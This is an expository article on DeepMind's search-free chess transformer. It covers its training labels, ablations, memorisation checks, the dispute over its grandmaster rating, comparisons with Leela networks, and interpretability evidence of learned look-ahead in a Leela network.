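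The curve is steepest around equality. Going from 0 to +100 centipawns raises the winning chance by 9.1 percentage points and crosses more than eleven bins. Going from +900 to +1,000 adds about one percentage point, little more than the width of one bin. The labels are therefore more precise for moves in a balanced game, where a small difference may decide the result, than for moves that all win easily.

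The top bin starts at a winning chance of 127/128, or 99.2%, which corresponds to about 1,316 centipawns. Every larger advantage goes into the same bin. So does every forced checkmate, because Ruoss and colleagues assign it a winning chance of 100% however many moves it takes. A mate in three and a mate in five have identical labels, so the labels don't train the network to prefer the faster one, which affects how it finishes won games.

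### Why the revised version smooths the labels

In the first version, the target distribution put all its weight on the correct bin. For a one-pawn advantage, the target was 1 for the 76th bin and 0 for the other 127. The loss therefore depended only on the probability that the network gave to the 76th bin. It was the same whether the network put the remaining probability in the 77th bin, which is almost right, or in the third.

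The revised version spreads the target over neighbouring bins with a method called HL-Gauss. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, tested this method on several tasks, including DeepMind's chess setup. It places a normal distribution around the correct value *y*, with standard deviation σ, and gives each bin the part of the distribution that falls inside it. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *w* the width of a bin:

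*q*k = Φ((*z*k + *w*/2 − *y*) / σ) − Φ((*z*k − *w*/2 − *y*) / σ)

Farebrother and colleagues set σ to 0.75 bin widths by default, which spreads nearly all the weight over about six bins. For an advantage of one pawn, the target becomes:

| Bin | Winning chance covered | Label on one bin | Smoothed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 57.0–57.8% | 0 | 0.014 |
| 75 | 57.8–58.6% | 0 | 0.179 |
| 76 | 58.6–59.4% | 1 | 0.486 |
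| 77 | 59.4–60.2% | 0 | 0.285 |
| 78 | 60.2–60.9% | 0 | 0.035 |
| 79 | 60.9–61.7% | 0 | 0.001 |

The 77th bin gets more weight than the 75th because 59.1% lies in the upper part of the 76th. The smoothed label therefore records where in the bin the evaluation fell, which the one-bin label does not. With this label, a network that puts its probability in a neighbouring bin incurs a smaller loss than one that puts it in a distant bin.

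Farebrother and colleagues trained chess networks of all three sizes with both kinds of label and tested them on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. The smoothed labels did better, and the largest network trained on them almost matched AlphaZero with 400 simulations. To study why smoothing helps, they used Atari video games. A wide range of values for σ beat a label spread over only the two nearest bins, and the best σ did not depend on the number of bins. This suggested to them that smoothing reduces overfitting and lets the network exploit the order of the bins. They also found that cross-entropy with smoothed labels tolerates noise better than squared error. Stockfish's 50-millisecond evaluations have a different kind of noise, but the chess experiment did not test whether this is why smoothing helped.

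### How strong the networks became

The table compares the largest transformer with the three versions of AlphaZero in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. The final column is calculated from the ratings using the Elo formula.

| Program | How it chooses a move | Elo | Expected score of the 270-million network against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | Most probable move | 1777 | 95% |
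| AlphaZero, value network | Best position after one move | 1992 | 85% |
| DeepMind transformer, 270 million | Highest move value | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero, both networks | Tree search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 27% |

Tree search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and 478 to its value network. The transformer, which doesn't search, is rated 307 points above the value network alone. It runs its network about 29 times per move, while AlphaZero with search uses 400 simulations.

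The comparison favours the transformer in that AlphaZero's policy learned to guide a search rather than to play alone. But AlphaZero's networks had more training data, from 44 million games compared with the transformer's 10 million. The table therefore does not show whether Stockfish's evaluations are better training material than self-play. Leela's results suggest that they are not, at least for play without search, since BT4's policy finished 75 points above DeepMind's network in Monroe and colleagues' tournament.

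The revised paper also added Leela to the comparison, as a policy network, as a value network that looks one move ahead, and with 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues used a network from the T82 series, the largest in Leela's catalogue at the time. It is a transformer with 15 layers and about 95 million parameters, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). The comparison was therefore between two transformers with different training, rather than between a transformer and one of Leela's older convolutional networks.

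The largest transformer and AlphaZero with search scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other on puzzles, a gap too small to be meaningful. Ruoss and colleagues measured 95.4% for the transformer, while Monroe and colleagues measured 94.2% for the same transformer on the same puzzles, so the details of the test alone can shift the result by a point.

Puzzle accuracy can rise while playing strength falls. Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 further on puzzles, and its accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80%. But in games without search, it became 258 Elo points weaker than the original, enough to score only about one point in every five games against it. A network trained only on positions with a winning tactic may come to favor tactical moves where no tactic works. DeepMind's networks did not have this problem because they trained on positions from whole games, but most of the experiments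 on their design used puzzle accuracy as a main measure.

A shallow search can make up for a small network on this test. *Biological Processing Units* (2025) describes a network of about 2 million parameters, with wiring taken from an insect's brain. Using an alpha-beta search that looked ahead three moves by each side, it solved 91.71% of the puzzles, more than DeepMind's 9-million-parameter transformer did.

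### Which training target works best

To save compute when comparing design choices, Ruoss and colleagues trained versions of the 9-million-parameter network on 1 million games and tested them on 1,000 puzzles. They also measured how often each version chose Stockfish's top move and how well its ranking of all the legal moves matched Stockfish's. They scored the match between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The figures in this and the following ablations come from the first version of the paper.

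| Target | Puzzle accuracy | Stockfish's top move | Kendall's τ | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move values | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 | +492 ± 31 | +252 ± 22 |
| Position values | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 | +257 ± 23 | +264 ± 22 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 | 0 ± 28 | 0 ± 24 |

Each Elo column comes from a separate tournament between the three networks, with the best-move network set to zero.

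When trained on the same games, a model that predicts move values plays much better than one that predicts position values or best moves. But a million games provide about 1.6 billion move values and only 55 million position values or best moves. Ruoss and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 40 million examples for each target. The models trained on move values and position values then differed by only 12 points, which is within the margin of error. The advantage of move values over position values thus comes from having about 29 times as many labels from the same games, which take Stockfish about 29 times as much work to produce.

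The best-move network got closer but stayed about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues think this is because its labels record only the top move. They suspect that training on a probability for every move would largely close the gap, but they did not try it. Leela's policy networks are trained this way, using each move's share of the search's visits. Their strength is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it, because they also differ in architecture and training games.

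The three networks had equal training data but use different amounts of computation to choose a move. The best-move network runs once, while the other two run about 29 times in an average position. Some of the 250-point difference may come from this additional computation. AlphaZero's value and policy networks differ by a similar 215 points, and BT4's by 92.

### Data, size and depth

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that strong play emerges only when both the dataset and the network are large enough. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. With larger datasets, networks of the sizes tested did not overfit, and bigger ones did better.

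Monroe and colleagues later rated the 136-million-parameter network 213 points above the 9-million-parameter one, a gain of about 54 points for each doubling in size. The last doubling, to 270 million, added 42 points. Each rating has a margin of error of at least 36 points, so the figures are too imprecise to show whether the benefit of size was starting to shrink.

If transformers spread an iterative computation across their layers, as has been suggested, more layers would allow a longer calculation. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers and adjusted their width to keep the number of parameters the same.

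| Layers | Puzzle accuracy | Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.3% | 54.4% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 59.9% |
| 8 | 81.3% | 62.3% |
| 16 | 80.4% | 62.3% |

Going from two layers to eight added 19 percentage points on the puzzles without adding parameters. Additional layers stopped helping at around eight in these runs and at about 16 in the revised paper.

The result is consistent with a network that works through variations layer by layer, but a network that only recognises patterns would also need some depth. To recognise a pinned piece, for example, it has to find the piece, the attacker and the king behind, and then combine them. A two-layer network has few steps for this. The levelling off is just as ambiguous, because deeper networks with the same number of parameters have narrower layers, and at some point the loss of width may cancel the gain from depth.

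Small differences in these experiments mean little. Several of the comparisons seem to include the same default setup, yet its puzzle accuracy varies from 81.3% to 83.3%, about as much as chance would produce on 1,000 puzzles. The difference between eight layers and 16 is no larger than that variation. The number of bins also made no clear difference to puzzle accuracy, which stayed between 83.0% and 84.4% from 16 bins to 256.

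Giving Stockfish more time per move did not help. Networks trained on evaluations of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of the puzzles, respectively. The accuracy of Stockfish's evaluations apparently did not limit a network of this size. A larger network might benefit from more accurate evaluations, but the experiment did not include one.

### Could the network have memorised the answers?

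A network trained on half a billion positions might do well simply because it has seen the test positions before. Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7% of the boards in their test games and 1.33% of the boards in their puzzles also occur in the training data. The overlap is larger for the test games, presumably because they include the openings, where many games pass through the same positions.

The overlap is too small to matter for the puzzles. Out of 10,000 puzzles, 133 start from a board in the training data, and the largest transformer solved 9,540. Even if it had solved all 133 from memory, it would still have solved 9,407 of the remaining 9,867, or 95.3%. Agreement with Stockfish on the test games is weaker evidence, since about one in seven of those boards is also in the training data.

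The network is also too small to store its training data. With 128 bins, each label takes up to seven bits, so storing 15.3 billion labels individually would take about 13 gigabytes. The largest network's parameters take up about 1 gigabyte at 32 bits each. The network can therefore reproduce most of the labels only by finding regularities in them, and those regularities can also apply to new positions.

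Familiar openings don't explain the results either. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions, so even the starting position, which every game contains, appears only once in each pass through the training data. They also trained a network on data that kept the duplicates at their natural frequencies, so it saw common openings far more often. Its puzzle accuracy was 49.9%, compared with 83.3% for the network trained without duplicates. Variety in the training positions evidently helped much more than repetition. The comparison used puzzles and a test set without duplicates, so it doesn't show which network would play openings better.

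Checking for exact matches doesn't rule out near matches. A puzzle may differ from a training position by a single pawn on the far side of the board, and the network could reuse the answer. Such near matches are more likely because both sets come from Lichess games. But copying from a similar position is risky because moving one pawn can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder. To solve 95% of puzzles this way, the network would have to detect which differences matter, which goes well beyond memorising positions. A separate test is to change the kind of position. In Chess960, where the pieces start in a random order, DeepMind's smallest network plays much worse.

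Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a language model with 25 million parameters, on 13.3 million puzzle positions and their best moves. None of the test positions was in the training data. KinGPT solved 71.9% of 300 puzzles with a mate in one, two or three, while ChessGPT, a language model with 3 billion parameters trained on a wide range of chess texts and games, solved 16.1%. Tang attributes such results largely to pattern-matching and argues that they don't show a deeper understanding of the game.

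Another version of KinGPT learned only from positions in Stockfish's games against weaker versions of itself. It solved 2.1% of the puzzles and produced a legal move in 28.3% of the positions. Tang suggests that puzzle skill may be hard to learn from ordinary game positions. But this version had only 54,681 training positions, about 1/240 as many as the puzzle version, so the small amount of data could also explain the failure. DeepMind's networks learned from game positions too, but they had 530 million of them and became very good at puzzles.

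DeepMind's largest transformer generalizes, in the sense that it finds good moves in positions that were not in its training data. But neither this nor its playing strength shows whether it relies on learned patterns or computes the consequences of moves.

### The distance to Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues describe the network as a remarkably good approximation of Stockfish, but write that a perfect one is "still beyond reach". Their largest network did not close the gap to Stockfish. They thought the trends with network size and amount of data suggested that the gap would eventually close, but did not claim this was certain.

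The smaller ablation network picked Stockfish's top move in 63% of the test positions, but its ranking of all legal moves had a Kendall's τ of only 0.259. Many positions contain a dozen moves of nearly equal value, and both Stockfish's short searches and the network may order these more or less at random. Misordering them makes little difference in a game, but missing the only move that holds a position does serious damage. Chess masters who reviewed the largest network's games found that most of its losses to other programs came from a single tactical mistake in each game. Its Lichess rating was almost 600 points higher against people, who punish such mistakes less reliably.

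Stockfish makes far fewer mistakes of this kind, even at the 0.05 seconds per move used for the training labels. In Tang's test, Stockfish 18 found a correct move at that speed in every position of the 300 mating puzzles. The largest transformer failed 4.6% of the puzzles it was tested on, a different and more varied set.

Ruoss and colleagues point out that a network trained this way is also unlikely to become much stronger than its teacher. Leela's labels improve along with the network, but ChessBench is a fixed set of 50-millisecond Stockfish evaluations. A larger network can reproduce them more faithfully and average out some of their errors, but improving the labels would require new searches.

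## The dispute over the 2895 rating, 2024 to 2026

DeepMind's claim to grandmaster-level chess rests mainly on its largest transformer's Lichess blitz rating of 2895. The first version of *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) also reported a Lichess rating 596 points lower for the same network, which had played as two separate bots. The higher rating came from a bot that accepted games only from people. The lower rating came from a bot that also accepted games from programs, and because people on Lichess seldom challenge bots, fewer than 4.5% of its games were against people.

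| Program | Opponents | Lichess blitz rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind transformer, 270 million | People only | 2895 | 174 |
| DeepMind transformer, 270 million | Almost all bots | 2299 | 228 |
| DeepMind transformer, 136 million | Almost all bots | 2156 | 169 |
| DeepMind transformer, 9 million | Almost all bots | 2054 | 553 |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | Almost all bots | 2713 | 30 |

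On a single scale, a player rated 2895 would score 97% against one rated 2299. The 2895 rating, from games against people, is the outlier, since the ratings from games against programs agree much more closely. Stockfish was 414 points above the largest transformer on Lichess and 407 points above it in the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran. The smallest transformer was 245 points below the largest on Lichess and 292 below it in the tournament.

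### Draws by repetition and unfinished wins

The network handles two situations badly, and both weaknesses come from the way its designers set up the input and the labels.

A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. The network's input contains no history, so the program keeps a record of the game outside the network. If a move would bring about the third repetition, the program replaces the network's estimate for that move with 50%, the value of a draw. The network then avoids the repetition when it is winning and chooses it when it is losing. But this check covers only the next move. Ruoss and colleagues concede that their bots can't plan ahead to avoid a position in which the opponent can force a repetition.

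In *Grand-master Level Chess without Search*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2024) argues that no network trained on single positions could learn the threefold repetition rule. An opponent who knows this can repeat positions to draw a lost game. Goldberg doubts that training on complete games would help much either, because strong players avoid repeating positions when they are winning, so their games contain few examples of the mistake.

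The other weakness appears when the network is winning easily. All forced mates have the same label, so training does not favour the short ones. In one game, the smallest transformer played White against a person rated 2145. A knight check on h6 would have forced mate in three, but the network played a knight check on d6, which led to mate in five. The longer mate is a problem only because the network may not carry it out. It evaluates each position from scratch, with no record of its earlier moves, so on the next turn it may start on a different win.

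A network that keeps making unnecessary moves has more chances to go wrong. If it had a 1% chance of a serious mistake on each move, thirty unnecessary moves would give it a 26% chance of making at least one. Goldberg gives the example of two rooks against a lone king, where nearly every rook move keeps the win. The network could move its rooks around aimlessly without giving mate, until the opponent could claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. He argues that no grandmaster would play like this, and that the choice of labels therefore rules out true grandmaster play.

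That is a fair point about how the network finishes games, but it has little bearing on how the network reaches winning positions. The defect also seems fixable without search, since labels that gave faster mates a higher value would at least train the network to prefer them.

### Stockfish as a finisher

Ruoss and colleagues instead used Stockfish as the remedy. When the network gives all of its top five moves a winning chance above 99%, the program checks this with Stockfish. If Stockfish's evaluation confirms it, the program plays whichever of the five moves Stockfish ranks highest.

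Goldberg objects that the Stockfish fallback brings search back into a system presented mainly as search-free. He is right about the moves Stockfish chose, because it explores a tree of continuations during the game before it picks a move. Ruoss and colleagues claim search-free play only for the networks that predict move values or best moves, but the move-value network also used the fallback on Lichess.

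The fallback lets Stockfish choose only among moves that the network already rates as winning, and only when there are at least five of them, so it doesn't help the network reach a winning position. But a rating depends on final results, and Stockfish presumably turned some draws into wins, so the 2895 is a rating for the network and a searching engine together.

Ruoss and colleagues don't report how often Stockfish took over or how the bot would have done without it. The effect was probably small against people, who tend to resign in positions where Stockfish took over. Bots more often play on, so Stockfish probably helped more against them. Without it, the 2299 rating might have been lower and the gap wider.

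### Why people and bots produced different ratings

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap and say that the precise causes are not entirely clear.

One explanation for the gap between the network's ratings against people and against bots is that people resign and many bots don't, so bots give the network more chances to spoil a won game. The network surely lost some points this way, but this can't explain most of the gap. If its true strength on the bots' scale were 2895, it would score 97% against bots rated 2299. For unfinished wins alone to lower that to 50%, about 94 of every 100 games would have to change from wins to draws. The fallback should have prevented many such draws, and the chess masters who reviewed the games attributed most of the losses to tactical blunders.

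Another possible reason is that people and bots form almost separate rating pools. Because the two groups play few games against each other, their scales can drift apart, so the same rating can represent different strengths in each. Stockfish's rating suggests that this happened. Among bots, Stockfish was rated 2713, 182 points below the network's rating among people. If both ratings were on the same scale, the network would be expected to score 74% against Stockfish, the engine it learned from. But the ratings from DeepMind's tournament imply that Stockfish should score about 91% against the network.

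People on Lichess may have higher ratings than bots of the same strength, or the transformer may do unusually well against people. Ruoss and colleagues could have tested this by having Stockfish or another familiar engine play only people. If the rating scales differed, that engine's rating would also have been higher than against bots, by a similar amount. Their largest transformer is the only player for which they reported a rating against people.

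The remaining explanation is that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes that bots punish more severely than people do. This could in principle account for a gap of any size. Suppose the network makes a losing blunder in 45% of its games and wins the rest. It would score 55% against opponents who punish every blunder and 97% against opponents who punish only one in fifteen.

The masters' examples fit this account. In one lost game, the network captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White pushed a pawn to g4, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened the queen's line to it, and won the bishop. In another game, the network sacrificed a piece to expose a human opponent's king. The sacrifice was unsound according to Stockfish, but the opponent blundered six moves later and lost. The masters described the network's style as optimistic and said it tended to choose moves that set the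 opponent difficult problems, even when those moves weren't objectively best. This style should work better against people with little time than against programs that calculate well.

But the masters' review was qualitative, and Ruoss and colleagues did not count how often people and bots punished comparable mistakes. Misaligned rating scales and unpunished blunders probably explain most of the 596-point gap, but the data can't show how much each contributed.

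### Leela's networks and the revised paper

The first version of the paper said the network was, to the authors' knowledge, the strongest chess engine without explicit search. It mentioned Leela as an engine that searches, but compared the transformers only with AlphaZero's networks, a language model and Stockfish. Leela's networks had used transformers since 2022.

The Leela Chess Zero project responded in the same month with *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network*. The developers tested their networks on Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800 and took DeepMind's results from a chart in DeepMind's paper. They tested their value networks the way DeepMind had tested AlphaZero's, by evaluating the position after every legal move. Leela's newest value networks clearly outperformed DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer. BT4's policy network also solved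 more of the puzzles than the transformer, with only one forward pass per position.

The developers had an interest in the outcome, and they used different puzzles from DeepMind's. They had a rough check on this difference, since T30, an older Leela network with AlphaZero's architecture, scored about the same on their puzzles as AlphaZero had on DeepMind's. The policy result is less secure. BT4 has several policy outputs, of which the developers used one called "optimistic", and they caution that comparing a policy with DeepMind's move values is not an exact comparison. Later tests by Monroe and colleagues on the full range of DeepMind's puzzles confirmed the lead of BT4's value network but found its policy slightly weaker than the transformer.

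In February 2024, an independent engine developer also published a rebuttal with "Contra" in its title. The developer complained that the paper had left out relevant earlier work. Another objection was that the paper used human masters, who are hundreds of Elo points weaker than Stockfish, to judge a position on which the network and Stockfish disagreed.

In that position, the network had Black and chose to capture a knight with its rook on b4. It evaluated the position as better for Black, while Stockfish chose a knight move and evaluated the position as better for White. The masters agreed with Stockfish, and one move later the network's own evaluation also favoured White. White recaptured, Black took back with a knight, and White's queen won that knight by attacking it while giving check. The objection therefore doesn't change the verdict, and people who analyse with an engine's help can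 judge a position better than their ratings suggest. The example better illustrates the network's tactical mistakes, since the refutation began with an ordinary exchange and a short search would have found it.

By October, Ruoss and colleagues had retitled the paper *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, dropping the references to grandmasters and playing without search. The revision included a Leela network in the main comparison, and they acknowledged that Leela's networks reach higher Elo ratings without search than their own transformers. They added that the Leela project explicitly aims for very strong play with little computation and achieves it with adaptations specific to chess. Their own goal was to approximate Stockfish with a standard architecture and supervised training. These changes answer the complaint about Leela without weakening the main finding, which never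 depended on having the strongest network.

However, the revision mistakenly describes the Leela network, T82, as convolutional. The evidence shows that it is a transformer. Its full name in Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* is T82-768x15x24h, and the same list includes a BT3-768x15x24h. Lc0 described BT3 in 2024 as a transformer with 768 numbers per square, 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer. The "24h" in T82's name would make no sense for a purely convolutional network, which has no attention heads. Lc0 also named T78 as its strongest convolutional network, and *Best Networks* puts T78 among its older "legacy" networks while recommending T82 for current use. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also treats T82 as a transformer.

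Leela Chess Zero's terminology may have caused the confusion. Its list of networks gives the width and depth of each one, including BT3 and BT4, under "Filters" and "Blocks", which are terms for convolutional networks. Its documentation also describes T80, an earlier training run with a similar name, as having 15 residual blocks and 512 filters.

The label affects how to interpret the comparison. T82 is a transformer that represents the board square by square, so its lead over DeepMind's networks could come from its architecture, its training or its record of earlier positions, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. If T82 were convolutional, its success would suggest that Leela's training could make up for an older architecture.

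### The evidence for the word "grandmaster"

Other critics asked whether a Lichess rating of 2895 amounts to grandmaster strength. *Skepticism About DeepMind's “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares it with the FIDE rating of 2500 required for the grandmaster title. It includes a guess that Lichess ratings are 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings for equally strong players, and possibly more at the top. Magnus Carlsen's highest Lichess rating, for example, was 500 points above his highest FIDE rating. Subtracting 200 to 500 points from 2895 gives 2395 to 2695, a range that includes 2500. A commenter who often plays on Lichess was more confident, and put most grandmasters' blitz ratings there at 2600 to 2800.

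The way the bot got its human opponents adds to the uncertainty. Lichess doesn't pair bots with people automatically, so a person has to find the bot in a list and challenge it. The post's author doubted that people who do this are typical players.

One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people ranging from beginners to grandmasters. The LessWrong poster accepted this and added an update at the top of the post saying that the bot was as good as described.

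The 6–0 result is real evidence. Against an equal opponent, a player would win six games in a row about once in 64 attempts, and less often if some games were drawn. But the result concerns only one opponent, and the researchers had not published the games or the conditions. They said that titled players don't like to lose publicly, that there were legal obstacles, and that meaningful statistics would require many more games.

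Two losses in 365 games show that the network was much stronger than most of its opponents, but they don't determine its rating precisely. If the network won all the other games, the Elo formula would place it about 900 points above its average opponent. Two more losses would cut that lead to about 780. Lichess calculates ratings differently, but any system has trouble rating a player who almost never loses. The opponents' own ratings may be unreliable too. One of the paper's authors wrote that many of the players rated around 1500 were using secondary accounts and were much stronger than their ratings. In that case, the network would have gained too few rating points for beating them, and its rating might be too low.

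Time controls raise a more basic doubt about the label. The network evaluates each legal move once and gains nothing from further time, whereas a person can use two hours to check a sacrifice or look for a hidden defence. A grandmaster who struggles against it in blitz might therefore do much better in a classical game. Another commenter on the post asked for games at tournament time controls against players of about International Master strength, one title below grandmaster, but the revised paper did not include any. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the network under official tournament conditions. They also warn that repeat opponents might learn to exploit its weaknesses, because its play is fairly predictable. The program varies its moves only during the first five moves of a game.

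The evidence makes it plausible that the network can compete with grandmasters in online blitz, but very little of it comes from outside Lichess. In a 2026 review of the field, Miłosz and colleagues found only one other report of games between a person and such a network, a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Even winning all five games would not have shown grandmaster strength. Ignoring draws, a player rated 2500 would do so about 62% of the time, and a player rated 2300 about 25% of the time.

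Miłosz and colleagues also point out that an interpretability study of the BT4 checkpoint they trained uses "grandmaster-level" in its title, and that such labels are based on online blitz or games between engines. They had no classical games to judge by, so they chose the more conservative "master".

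## Evidence that a Leela network represents future moves, 2024

Playing strength can't show whether a network looks ahead, so Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), looked inside a Leela network during a single forward pass. They found that, on a selected set of difficult puzzles, the network represents the move it will play on its next turn and often relies on this information to choose its current move.

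The network is T82, the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues later added to their comparison. Jenner and colleagues give its size as 109 million parameters, more than the later figure of 95 million. A Lichess bot using only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2600.

T82 normally receives the seven previous positions along with the current one. The experiments use altered copies of each position, and it would have been hard to invent a plausible history for every copy. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further, until it behaved the same with or without the history. It stayed as strong as before on puzzles and in games against the original. Their code is public, and running all the experiments takes about a day on a fast graphics processor.

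### A knight sacrifice on g6

In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move is knight to g6, which checks the black king on h8. The white queen covers g8, so Black has to take the knight with the h-pawn. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 for checkmate.

Jenner and colleagues count the moves of the two players separately:

| Move | Player | In the example | Target square |
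|---|---|---|---|
| First | Network | Knight to g6 | g6 |
| Second | Opponent | Pawn takes knight | g6 |
| Third | Network | Rook from d4 to h4, mate | h4 |

The network receives only the starting position and must choose the first move. A network that looks ahead would need to represent the rook's arrival on h4 somewhere in its internal state, which contains hundreds of thousands of numbers. Leela scores a move using the final vectors of the move's starting and target squares. To narrow the search, Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers handle future moves similarly. Information about the rook's move would then be in the vector for h4 or d4.

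### Finding puzzles that heuristics don't solve

Many puzzles would be useless for this experiment because a network can solve them by recognising a familiar pattern. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions were at least three moves long. They filtered these puzzles using another, much weaker Leela network called Little Demon 2, a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as T82.

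A puzzle stayed in the set only if it met three conditions. Little Demon 2 had to give each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less, which suggests that they are hard to find from simple patterns. T82 had to give each of those moves at least 50%, so it solves the whole puzzle. Little Demon 2 also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which makes the reply fairly obvious. If the opponent had two good replies, the right third move would depend on which one was played, so there would be no single future move to look for.

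The filtering left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues picked the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles, and didn't adjust them to improve the later results. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a LessWrong post with the same title as the paper, Jenner recalls that the effects were often small and noisy before they removed the puzzles that a weak network could solve.

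A puzzle that Little Demon 2 fails to solve doesn't necessarily require look-ahead. T82 is far larger and could have learned more elaborate heuristics that the small network lacks the capacity to represent. The filter helps rule out simple heuristics as an explanation for T82's success, but the experiments must test whether it relies on more elaborate ones.

The selection also raised the share of puzzles whose first two moves go to the same square from 47% to 83%. As in the example, the solver often gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. Sacrifices are presumably hard for a weak network because losing a piece is usually bad.

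### Measuring a change in log-odds

The experiments interfere with the network and measure how much less it favours the correct first move. The measure is the move's log-odds. If the network gives the move a probability *p*, then:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. If an intervention lowers the log-odds by 1.88, the new probability is 1 / (1 + e^1.88) = 1/7.55, or about 13%. The same reduction takes a move from 90% to 58%, since the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.32, and the network would still play it. A large reduction therefore doesn't always change which move the network plays, but the measure puts interventions on a common scale whether the move's initial probability was fairly high or close to 100%.

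### Swapping the contents of one square

The first test uses activation patching, which needs the original position and a "corrupted" copy with one small change. The network first runs on the corrupted copy, and its internal state is saved. It then runs on the original, but after one of the layers, the vector for a single square is replaced with the saved vector for that square, and the remaining layers continue from there. If the correct move loses probability, the replaced vector must have held information that the network needed and that differs between the two positions. With 64 squares and 15 layers, there are 960 places to try in each puzzle.

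The result of patching depends heavily on how the position is changed. If the corrupted position were completely different, almost every vector would differ, and patching would do damage everywhere. Jenner and colleagues wanted a change that ruins the winning move for a reason that is easy to miss. For each puzzle, their program generated a few hundred legal candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept a candidate only if T82's probability for the winning move fell below 10% while Little Demon 2's log-odds for it fell by no more than 0.2. It also rejected changes that made the solver's position much better, because these often offered another excellent move, such as capturing a queen. From the remaining candidates, it chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least.

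In the example, the corrupted copy differs on h6. It presumably has an extra pawn there, since the rook on h4 can check the king on h8 only if h6 is empty. The knight can still go to g6, but the rook's check two moves later no longer works.

When this position is patched, the squares that matter change from layer to layer. In an early layer, the swap matters most on h6. In layer 10 it matters a great deal on h4, and in a late layer it matters most on g6. The early and late results are expected, because h6 is the only square that differs between the two inputs, and the network's final score for the knight move is read partly from g6. The architecture does not explain the effect on h4 in the same way. That square has the same contents in both inputs, so by layer 10 its vector must contain some information about the change on h6.

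The same sequence appears across the whole set. Replacing the layer 10 vector for the third move's target square reduces the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, with a margin of error of 0.04. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded that square, the first move's target and the corrupted square, then took the largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle. These largest effects average only 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

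This comparison is demanding because the rest of the board can be represented by a different square in each puzzle, whichever has the largest effect. If some squares mattered simply because they are important in chess, such as those next to the king, they should often have produced large effects too. The future target square still has more than three times the effect of the strongest other square.

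The evidence that the network represents the opponent's move is much weaker. When the first two moves have different target squares, the second move's target doesn't stand out as the third's does. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much representation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network doesn't make the first move look worse. They also don't know why the information is mainly on target squares rather than on the squares the pieces leave.

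### One weight in one attention head

Only attention heads move information between squares, so if the network uses information on h4 to choose a move to g6, one or more heads must carry it there. Jenner and colleagues repeated the patching, this time swapping the output of one head at a time. Of the 360 heads, L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. Its layer fits the first experiment, in which the third move's target square was important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target square dominated after layer 12.

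Each head has 4,096 attention weights per position, one for every pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in head L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. A weight picked at random would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of being that one.

A large attention weight may not affect the output, so the next step was to remove it, an intervention called ablation. In the example, this would mean setting the weight from h4 to g6 in L12H12 to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights in each forward pass, yet in more than 10% of the puzzles, removing this one weight lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. That would reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

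As a control, Jenner and colleagues kept this weight and set the head's other 4,095 weights to zero, which did much less damage. This shows that L12H12 matters in these puzzles mainly because it links the two target squares.

The control gives the opposite result in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves go to different squares. In these puzzles, removing the other 4,095 weights has a larger effect than removing the single link, and patching the whole head has less effect than it does elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues think that L12H12 may have a different function in these positions. They also tried removing the link from the third move's target to the second's, in case the information was going to the opponent's square instead, but the effect was even smaller. L12H12 may therefore be partly specialised for sacrifices like the one on g6, though the average over all puzzles does not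 show this.

Even in the full set, the effect is below 1.5 in most puzzles. Removing one weight leaves 359 other heads intact, so the information could still reach the first move's target by other routes.

### Heads that follow the pieces

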